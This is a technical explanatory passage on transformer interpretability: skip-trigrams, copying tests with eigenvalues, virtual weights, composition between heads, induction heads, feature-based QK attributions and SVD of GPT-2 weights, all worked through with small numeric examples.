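To find skip-trigrams, the researchers chose a source token and looked for the largest entries in the two tables. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives the example of the source token "perfect". The destination tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" all attend strongly to it, and attending to it mostly raises the logit of "perfect", with smaller increases for "super", "absolute" and "pure". So if a hotel review has already used "perfect", the head makes it more likely to appear again after "the view is".

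Most heads used much of their capacity for this kind of copying. Some of it depended on how the tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but without the space, as after an opening quotation mark, it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in this situation. At "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

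For some other skip-trigrams, readers need knowledge from outside the weights to understand why an entry is large. One links "Israel" and "K" to "nes", which looks like noise to a reader who doesn't know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling cases into a search engine to see how it completes them.

The tables also leave out position. Each model had a few heads that mainly attended to certain relative positions, such as the previous token. Because the models add a position vector p to each x before computing queries and keys, the full score is

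(xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + pⱼ),

which expands into four terms. The token table contains only xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. For a head that always attends to the previous token, the term pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ matters most, and the largest entries in the token table would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep in bay"

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but each of a head's tables relates only two. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as a product,

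f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c),

where a is the source, b the destination and c the next token. Once the source is fixed, the head can't choose a different output for each destination.

Suppose that one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Invented numbers show what happens. The head gives "keep" 0.6 of its attention from "in" and 0.5 from "at". In its OV circuit, "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by 4 and that of "bay" by 3. Multiplying the attention by the OV entry gives the head's contributions:

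| Present token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| at | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The entries for "in mind" and "at bay" are useful, but the head also raises "in bay" and "at mind". Whatever the numbers, the product of the two useful entries (here 2.4 × 1.5) equals the product of the two unwanted ones (here 1.8 × 2.0), because both contain the same four factors. Attention is never negative, so a head that raises both correct phrases must also raise both wrong ones.

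The researchers call this a bug, though they think the trade-off is probably good for the model overall. They often found such errors in the expanded tables, which pleased them because they could use the weights to explain behaviour that would look senseless to someone who saw only the model's outputs. In the example, raising the logit for "bay" by 1.8 makes it about six times as likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same.

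However, this is only one head's contribution. The direct path could lower the logit of "bay" after "in" by the same amount, which would do little harm to the model's predictions because "in bay" is rare anyway. Another head could also take over one of the phrases. So the tables show that the head pushes towards "keep in bay", but not how often the whole model would produce it. Elhage and colleagues left open how much these bugs reduce accuracy and whether larger models have them too.

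### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

Nobody can inspect every entry of these tables, so the researchers used eigenvalues to summarize whether a head copies. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is an OV circuit, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "cats", and let each column of M give the effect of attending to one of them:

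```
copying head       swapping head
  3   1              1   3
  1   3              3   1
```

Attending to "cat" raises "cat" by 3 and "cats" by 1 in the copying head, and raises "cat" by 1 and "cats" by 3 in the swapping head. The eigenvalues are 4 and 2 for the copying head, and 4 and −2 for the swapping head. The −2 corresponds to the difference between the two tokens, because the swapping head reverses the sign of that difference. One possible summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 for the copying head and about 0.33 for the swapping head.

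Analyzing an OV circuit with 50,000 rows directly would take a lot of computation. But the circuit is a product of two narrower matrices, W_U W_O and W_V W_E, and multiplying them in the opposite order gives a 64 by 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern in heads with untrained weights. In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, judged by their eigenvalues, which agreed with the tables.

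They don't regard the test as proof. The eigenvectors of an OV circuit need not be at right angles to each other, and this allows some odd cases. For example, the matrix

```
 −1   3
 −2   4
```

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it would receive a perfect score of 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. Positive eigenvalues mean that a head copies on average, not that it copies every token.

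The researchers also looked at the diagonal of each OV circuit, which gives each token's effect on its own logit, and measured how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures supported the same conclusion, but they aren't fully independent evidence because the sum of the diagonal entries always equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves, and help the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. They thought that decomposing the matrices in some way would probably describe heads better than a single number, and researchers later tried this with singular value decomposition.

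### How well this explains the model

Elhage and colleagues conclude that "there's no longer any algorithmic mystery" in a one-layer model. They compare their understanding to looking at a giant linear regression, or knowing what it means to query a large database. They admit that nobody could hold the contents in mind.

With 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads with two tables each, plus the direct path, bring the total to about 62 billion. A model of this size has only about 79 million parameters, nearly all of them in the embedding and unembedding, so path expansion makes the weights readable but the description about 800 times longer. Because the tables have low rank, their entries follow a much smaller number of patterns, but the researchers had no satisfactory way to extract these patterns.

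Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already handles it, so a reader who studies only the first head might wrongly conclude that the model hasn't learned it. Later evidence suggests that computations are often spread across heads in this way. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained an auxiliary network to imitate the attention layers of an 18-layer transformer, with features that could each use their own mixture of heads. When they limited every feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. These results, which they present as preliminary, suggest that a single head is often the wrong unit to read.

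Scores in the QK circuit are hard to compare across destinations. The softmax depends only on differences between the scores for one destination, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the attention. Suppose that "keep" and one other token are the only possible sources. If the destination is "in", both score 5 and each receives half the attention. If the destination is "at", "keep" scores 3 and the other token scores 0, so "keep" receives 95 percent of the attention even though its score is lower than it was for "in". Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalize the scores.

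A deeper problem, which they mention only in a footnote, is that sources compete for attention, so the attention to one depends on all the others in the text. If a third token with a score of 7 appears before "at", the attention to "keep" falls from 95 percent to about 2 percent. If this third token has no effect in the OV circuit, it only switches the head off.

No sum of independent skip-trigrams can behave like this. In such a sum, a token that cancels the effect of "keep" would have to lower the logit of "bay", even in texts without "keep". The head's two tables contain everything needed to calculate the result apart from position, so the comparison with a database is valid. But a list of the largest skip-trigrams is not a complete account of the model. To know which entries matter in practice, a reader also needs to know which tokens tend to occur together in text, which the weights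 don't show.

### Replacing tokens with learned features

In a deeper model, the token at a position may reveal little about what a head reads there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", which a table of tokens would not show. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

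Anthropic researchers have therefore rebuilt the QK circuit with learned features in place of tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. If feature i has direction fᵢ and activation aᵢ at the destination, and feature j has direction fⱼ and activation cⱼ at the source, the attention score becomes

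s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ) + terms with the biases and errors.

The number in brackets corresponds to an entry in the token table. The 2021 version is the special case in which exactly one feature, the token itself, is active at each position, with an activation of 1.

The researchers call the terms of this sum QK attributions. They developed them because Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on a prompt lead to the model's output, didn't explain the attention patterns. The graphs froze those patterns, as Elhage and colleagues had done in their thought experiment. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B, but not why it had attended to B rather than to A or C.

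QK attributions showed that a feature for correct answers, active on the option "1945", interacted with a feature at the end of the prompt for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. To use invented numbers, if these features have activations of 3 and 4 and the weight between them is 0.5, they add 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6 to the score for that option and nothing to the others, where the correct-answer feature is inactive. The researchers suppressed the correct-answer feature on option B and added it to one of the wrong options, and they regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of this account. They could not work out how the model had identified the correct answer, because the error terms obscured that part of the calculation.

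Another example comes closer to reading weights alone. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they conflict. They changed the answer from yes to no by increasing a feature for red and reducing one for yellow in the input to these heads. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed without features or prompts, fit the heads' behaviour: they were mostly positive for the matching heads and mostly negative for the conflict heads. Checking these signs is a version of the 2021 copying test, applied to where a head attends. But the researchers noticed the eigenvalues only after they had found the heads by other means.

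Even without such checks, researchers need activations to train the autoencoders, examples of what makes each feature fire to name it, and a run of the model on a particular prompt to obtain aᵢ and cⱼ. Only fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ is fixed once the features are known. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* computes tables of this fixed part for one layer of a small Google model, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained, so it needed no further runs of the model. The connections were often somewhat meaningful, although the OV tables were generally easier to interpret than the QK tables.

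Features don't remove the competition in the softmax either. QK attributions explain the score of one position, and a researcher still has to inspect the other positions by hand to learn why they received less attention. Jermyn and colleagues had already said that their biggest remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do. They tried to learn pairs of query and key features that would reproduce a head's attention pattern, but with the simplest kind of pair they could not reproduce it well with few features active.

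Explanations of single examples also don't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head with at least three unrelated functions, one of which involves years. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. Attributions on individual examples showed a feature for "1" interacting with a feature for the last three digits, which suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested all the years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

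## Two-layer attention-only transformers: virtual weights and induction heads

Every head in a one-layer model reads the token embeddings directly. In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output, so they can use information that the earlier heads have moved. Elhage and colleagues found that their small two-layer models used this ability mainly to form one kind of head, which continues a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it. They could explain most of how this kind of head works from the weights.

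### Virtual weights

No stored weight connects the first layer of a transformer to the twentieth. But the twentieth layer still receives the first layer's output, as one part of the sum in the residual stream. With W_O for the earlier layer's output weights and W_I for the later layer's input weights, as before, the direct connection between the two layers is

W_I W_O.

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. As an invented example, suppose that the stream has three dimensions and each layer has two units:

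```
W_I (layer 20)     W_O (layer 1)     W_I W_O
 2   1   0           1   0            4   0
 2  -1   5           2   0            0   5
                     0   1
```

The 4 means that increasing the activation of layer 1's first unit by 1 adds 4 to the input of layer 20's first unit. The zero below it is harder to spot from the separate matrices. Layer 20's second unit reads both coordinates that layer 1's first unit writes to, but the two contributions cancel: (2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) = 0. If layer 30 has input weights of (2, −1, 0) and (4, −2, 0), all its virtual weights from layer 1 are zero, so the two layers have no direct connection even though they use the same stream.

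Virtual weights don't depend on the choice of basis for the residual stream. They are especially useful for studying attention heads, because each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the stream. A head's dimension is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces.

### Three ways to combine two heads

An attention head has three sets of input weights (query, key and value), so it can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In Q-composition, the earlier output affects the later head's query, and so what it searches for. In K-composition, it affects the keys, and so which positions match the query. In V-composition, it affects the values, and so what the later head moves from the positions it attends to.

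V-composition doesn't change where the later head attends, so the pair acts like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If h₁ is the earlier head and h₂ the later one, the virtual head has the attention pattern A^h₂ A^h₁ and the OV matrix W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. The researchers often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggested that virtual heads may already move information that far.

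Path expansion turns the logits of a two-layer model into a sum, as it did for the one-layer model. With 12 heads per layer, the sum has one term for the direct path, 24 for individual heads and 144 for virtual heads.

Q- and K-composition appear only when the attention scores are expanded too. After the first layer, the stream at position i is

yᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σₖ Aʰᵢₖ Wʰ_OV xₖ,

where x is the embedding and h runs over the first-layer heads. A second-layer head computes its scores from y instead of x:

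sᵢⱼ = yᵢᵀ W_QK yⱼ.

Both yᵢ and yⱼ are sums of 13 parts, so this product has 169 terms. One compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. Another 12 involve K-composition alone, 12 involve Q-composition alone, and the remaining 144 involve both.

### Measuring composition

To find out which of these terms matter, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for each pair of heads. It uses the Frobenius norm, written ‖M‖, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the scores are

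- Q-composition: ‖W_QK²ᵀ W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
- K-composition: ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
- V-composition: ‖W_OV² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where the superscripts 1 and 2 label the heads. Dividing by the separate norms keeps a head from scoring well just because its weights are large.

Two small matrices show the extremes:

```
W_OV¹       W_QK² (a)      W_QK² (b)
1  0          1  0           0  1
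0  0          0  0           0  0
```

The earlier head writes only to the first coordinate. In case (a), the later head's key reads that coordinate, and the K-composition score is 1. In case (b), the key reads only the other coordinate, so the product and the score are both zero.

Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so the researchers subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In a stream of 768 dimensions, that average is about 1/√768, or 0.036. This is large enough to matter, because two heads that use all 64 of their dimensions equally can score at most 1/√64, or 0.125, even if they match perfectly. Most pairs of heads scored well below the random baseline, which suggests that training tends to reduce overlap between heads.

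In the model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only composition that stood out was K-composition with a single first-layer head. That head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the present token and the token two back. Several second-layer heads use its output to compute their keys. The other heads did not seem to compose with anything, so the researchers described them as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

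They later corrected this result. To save computation, their software had moved matrices from one end of a long product to the other, which preserves the eigenvalues used in the copying test but can change the Frobenius norm. In case (b) above, W_QK² W_OV¹ is zero, but W_OV¹ W_QK² has a norm of 1. The faulty score measured how much the later head builds its query from the same information that the earlier head moves. This is a good test for the heads they had found, so those heads stood out and other composition was hidden.

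In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is other composition too. Most importantly, two of the second-layer heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the model has more composition than they had thought. Their claim that most heads don't compose was based on the faulty figure, so it is less secure than the rest of the analysis.

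### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues call these second-layer heads induction heads. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next.

This behaviour follows from one K-composition term. Suppose that a first-layer head p attends entirely to the previous token. It adds W_OVᵖ xⱼ₋₁ to the stream at position j, so that each position now carries information about the token before it. Ignoring the other first-layer heads and any changes to the query, the second-layer score becomes

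sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖ xⱼ₋₁.

Because x is the embedding of a token t, the second term equals tᵢᵀ M tⱼ₋₁, where

M = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖ W_E.

Like the QK circuit of a one-layer model, M is a table with one row and one column per token, but it compares the present token with the token before the source rather than with the source. If M's diagonal entries are large and its other entries are small, position j gets a high score whenever the token at j − 1 is the same as the present token. The head therefore attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. If the head's OV circuit copies, the head then raises that token's logit.

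For example, the sequence could be "lamp river seven lamp", with a start marker in front. The table shows the attention from the last "lamp" if a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0.

| Position | Token | Token before it, as supplied by the previous-token head | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | lamp | start marker | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | river | lamp | 6 | 99.0% |
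| 3 | seven | river | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | lamp | seven | 0 | 0.2% |

The head attends almost entirely to "river". If the OV circuit gives "river" a weight of 5 to its own logit, that logit rises by about 5, which makes "river" roughly 140 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. If "river" comes next, the head then matches it at position 3 and predicts "seven". It can repeat a whole passage this way, one token at a time. When the current token has not appeared before, real induction heads attend to the start marker and have almost no effect.

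At position 2, the induction head's key has to read the shifted copy of "lamp", while its value has to read "river" itself. If the value also read the shifted copy, the head would raise the logit of "lamp" along with that of "river". So the previous-token head should have a strong virtual connection to the induction head's keys and a weak one to its values. Elhage and colleagues found strong K-composition and no significant V-composition, which fits this prediction.

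A one-layer model can't do this, because its keys depend only on each token and its position. It can copy "river" from earlier in the text, but only if it learned in training that "river" is a plausible word after "lamp". The induction head doesn't need these statistics, because M tests whether two tokens are the same, whichever tokens they are, and the OV circuit copies whichever token the head attends to.

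### Testing the explanation

Elhage and colleagues first saw this behaviour in ordinary text, where the simpler copying heads of a one-layer model would often attend to the same words. To tell the two kinds of head apart, they drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.

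They also tested the mechanism in the weights, with the eigenvalue summary they had used to detect copying. If the explanation is right, M should have mostly positive eigenvalues because it has to match each token with itself, and so should the OV circuit because it has to copy. When they plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

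They considered whether this test was circular, since they had picked these heads for their high K-composition. The positive eigenvalues are new evidence, although not proof, for the reason given earlier. A high composition score only means that M is large. M and −M have the same Frobenius norm, but a head with −M would attend less to matching tokens instead of more. The score also doesn't measure the OV circuit.

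Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the importance of the shifted keys by building the shift into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of its own position's key and the previous one:

kⱼ′ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁,

where training chooses σ between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer do what normally takes two. They measured in-context learning, which here means how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Transformers with two or more layers improve at this abruptly early in training, and ordinary one-layer models don't. With smeared keys, a one-layer model showed the abrupt improvement as well, and a two-layer model showed it sooner than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models had lacked a way to shift the keys.

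### Removing the virtual attention heads

The composition scores suggested that no single virtual attention head mattered much, but the small effects of all 144 could still add up. Elhage and colleagues wanted to remove all the virtual heads while keeping the individual heads. They could not do this by switching off part of the model, because setting a first-layer head's output to zero removes both its direct effect on the logits and its effect through later heads.

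Their solution was to run the model several times with the attention patterns fixed. To see how it works, replace the residual stream with a single number. The embedding is 1, a first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.5, and a second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 0.4. Normally the output is

1 + 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.1,

of which 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 comes from the virtual head.

The researchers first run the model normally and record its attention patterns. They run it again and save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Both heads then read only the embedding, so the saved outputs are 0.5 and 0.4. In a third run, they add these saved outputs instead of new ones, which gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. This total includes the direct path and both individual heads but not the virtual head. The difference in loss between this run and the normal one measures the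 combined contribution of all the virtual heads.

That contribution was fairly small in the two-layer model, where the individual second-layer heads were the most important to study. The experiment doesn't use the composition scores, so the software bug doesn't affect it. But it tests only V-composition, because it holds the attention patterns fixed. The researchers also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

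### What came from the weights and what came from running the model

The researchers derived the matching table M, the copying OV circuit and the link between the two heads from the weights, but they got the idea that the second-layer heads continue repeated sequences from watching where those heads attend. They displayed attention patterns over the opening of a Harry Potter novel and noticed that these heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, for instance within the names Dursley and Potter. They multiplied each attention share by the length of the value vector at the source, because a head with nothing to match often attends to a position from which it moves very little information.

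The previous-token head also got its name from its attention pattern. M determines how the later head compares tokens, but the comparison produces induction only if the first-layer head attends one position back. In principle, that head's position weights should show whether it does, but the published account relies on the observed attention pattern.

The previous-token head mainly supplies keys for another head, which becomes clear only from the K-composition. Its attention pattern alone would have been misleading, because it shows the head attending one token back, which might suggest that it helps predict common word pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that gradient-based methods could also miss the head's main use. When an induction head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the key hardly alters the attention, so the token before that position seems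 unimportant.

Two models can also show the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, has induction heads that work by "pointer arithmetic". Unlike the Anthropic models, GPT-2 adds position vectors to its residual stream. In the "lamp river seven lamp" example, an earlier head at position 4 would attend to the first "lamp" and copy its position vector, the one for position 1. The induction head would then rotate this vector into a query for position 2, which holds "river". This is Q-composition rather than K-composition. Both kinds of induction head would pass the test with repeated random tokens, so telling them apart requires looking at the weights or at what the earlier head moves.

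The 2021 paper worked through the mechanism of only one induction head in detail. Olsson and colleagues say they later reverse engineered others, but could not do so in models with MLP layers.

### Why the method stopped short of full transformers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so a method for attention heads alone could explain at most a third. Elhage and colleagues expected the true share to be smaller, because many heads read from MLP layers or write to them. Researchers also can't simply multiply together the weights on the two sides of an MLP neuron, because of the nonlinearity between them.

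This is less of a problem at the two ends of the model. In a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, the total input to the neurons is

W_I W_E t + Σₕ Aʰ(W_I Wʰ_OV W_E) t,

where W_I now contains the MLP's input weights and, in this shorthand, Aʰ mixes the tokens at different positions. The first product gives each token's direct effect on each neuron, and the others give its effect when a head attends to it. On the output side, W_U W_O gives each neuron's effect on every logit, and this holds for the last MLP layer of a model of any depth. So the virtual weights of such a neuron connect it to tokens that anyone can look up.

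In the middle of a deep model, both ends of a virtual weight may be neurons, and the reader has to work out what each one represents, as in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues had hoped this would be feasible because MLP layers have a privileged basis and their large number of neurons should reduce the need for neurons to share features. But they found few neurons they could interpret. The main exceptions were about 5 percent of the way through the model and often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

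The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. Even without MLP layers, a model with 12 heads per layer has 13ⁿ paths from tokens to logits after n layers, because each path either goes through one of the 12 heads or skips the layer. Two layers give 169 paths and 12 layers give about 23 trillion. The number of terms in an attention score grows even faster, because every path to the query combines with every path to the key. A third-layer head has 169 × 169 = 28,561 terms. Most of these are presumably tiny, but a reader still has to find the ones that matter. Layer normalization also rescales paths through different layers by different amounts, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

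All this communication has to pass through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer whose MLP layers each have four neurons per stream dimension. The first 25 layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these neurons have to pass signals through the stream to a similar number in the later layers. The stream is therefore a bottleneck, like the narrow layers in InceptionV1, and the researchers suppose that it carries its many signals in superposition. This was a major reason for studying virtual weights, which separate the connection between two layers from everything else in the stream.

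But virtual weights can mislead here too. The researchers saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative. Suppose an early neuron has a virtual weight of 3 to a late one, and a neuron between them erases its signal. The virtual weight is still 3, but the path through the middle neuron contributes about −3, so the early neuron has almost no effect on the late one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) expanded 2.9 million parameters of a one-layer model with an MLP into about 331 million virtual weights and found that some of the large ones did nothing useful or made predictions worse.

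### What carried over to larger models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer. They identified the heads by behaviour because analyzing weights and eigenvalues is much more complicated in models with MLP layers. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

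In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The heads formed at the same point in training when in-context learning suddenly improved. The researchers acknowledged that other kinds of composition might also develop then and contribute more in large models.

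Some heads in the 40-layer model met the definition but also did more abstract things. One attended to the matching word while the model translated between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads might use the same mechanism with more abstract features in place of tokens, but they could not trace it through the MLP layers.

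The later study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Luger and colleagues supports this suggestion for at least one head. They found induction heads throughout the model, with early ones often copying literally and later ones matching more loosely. In a poem, one of the looser heads attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head therefore matched sounds instead of tokens, but it then copied the line break exactly as a literal induction head would. However, the researchers found this by studying learned features on a particular text, not from the weights alone.

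The broader claim about in-context learning has weaker support. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) switched off heads in 12 language models and measured few-shot learning, the ability to perform a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Few-shot learning depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may help a model learn the more complex mechanism. Olsson and colleagues measured a different and more general quantity, the improvement in prediction over a long text, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the newer result makes it hard to treat induction heads as the main explanation for few-shot learning in large models.

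The description of the weights has held up better, at least in small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple and interpretable structure in the weight matrices that form an induction head in two-layer transformers. For a minimal task and a modified architecture, they proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head's appearance.

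Researchers have also traced composition between heads in GPT-2. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) maps which earlier heads affect a later head's attention scores when the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence, and shows that these connections generally affect how well the model performs this task. It finds them by analyzing activations on these sentences in a basis obtained by singular value decomposition, and explicitly does not use static analysis of weight matrices.

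## Singular value decomposition of transformer weights

Path expansion produced tables with billions of entries, but Elhage and colleagues had no good way to extract the much smaller number of patterns behind them. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture tried to do this for GPT-2 with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for splitting a matrix into simpler parts. They applied it to MLP weights as well as attention heads, and many of the parts corresponded to lists of words with an obvious theme.

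### Splitting a matrix into directions

SVD writes a matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength, and writes the result along one direction of the output:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions u. The strengths σ, called singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest.

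Take the matrix

```
M =   6   8
      4  -3
```

The matrix M, with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), has input directions v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and output directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1). Multiplying M by v₁ gives (10, 0), and multiplying it by v₂ gives (0, 5), so the singular values are 10 and 5. The input (1, 0) equals 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂. The output is therefore 10 × 0.6 = 6 along u₁ and 5 × 0.8 = 4 along u₂, which is the first column of M.

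The first piece is the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). M's squared entries add up to 125, and this piece accounts for 100 of that total. No other single piece could account for more. A few pieces can therefore summarize a large matrix if its singular values fall quickly.

The eigenvalue test for copying checked for inputs whose direction a matrix preserves. SVD lets the input and output directions differ, so it also works on matrices that aren't square, such as those of an MLP layer.

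### Turning a direction into a list of words

A direction in the residual stream is a list of numbers. To interpret it, researchers multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and list the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the unembedding has the rows (0.9, 0.1) for "fire", (0.8, 0.3) for "flame", (0.1, 0.9) for "the" and (−0.8, 0.2) for "ice". The direction (1, 0) then gives these tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.8, and a reader would probably label it "fire".

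Mor Geva and colleagues used this projection in 2022 to interpret MLP neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of its output weights to the stream, so these weights are a direction that the projection can turn into a list of words. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to every weight matrix in the model. A neuron's input weights also become a list of words, and a head's QK and OV matrices become tables of token pairs, like those of a one-layer model.

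These tables are exact in a one-layer attention-only model, but in the middle of a deep model, the projection depends on the assumption that the residual stream represents words in roughly the same way at every depth.

Dar and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for this. They trained GPT-2 further to judge film reviews, projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary, and obtained words that people use to praise or criticize films. They also used the vocabulary to compare the weights of two copies of BERT, a Google language model, whose training had started from different random numbers. Each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other well. They then transferred a film-review classifier from one model to another that had received only general training. In 30 percent of attempts, the transferred classifier was 70 percent accurate without further training, compared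 with about 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that the vocabulary does carry some information between models, though most attempts were less accurate.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) later tested the projection's predictions layer by layer in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They added directions from the model's weights to its residual stream and compared the change in each logit with the score from the unembedding. For MLP output directions, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24 (counting from zero), and 0.91 in the last layer. The word list is therefore almost no help in predicting how a direction from the early MLP layers changes the model's output, though the direction may still have a clear meaning for the layers that read it.

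### What Millidge and Black found in GPT-2

Millidge and Black first projected single neurons and were disappointed. They thought the published examples were cherry-picked and most neurons looked polysemantic, so they used SVD directions instead.

Millidge and Black computed the SVD of each weight matrix and kept the singular vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream. For an MLP, these are the directions that the input matrix reads from the stream and the directions that the output matrix writes to it. An OV matrix does both, so they could use both its left and right singular vectors. They then multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. None of this requires running the model on any text.

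Most of the examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The table describes the OV matrices of some of these heads.

| Head | Overall theme | Themes of single directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 10 | Reading, writing and media | Writing; recordings; newspapers and journals; Twitter |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Places | Mostly countries and cities, but one for computer operating systems |
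| Layer 19, head 5 | Law | Lawsuits; prisons; insurance; marriages |
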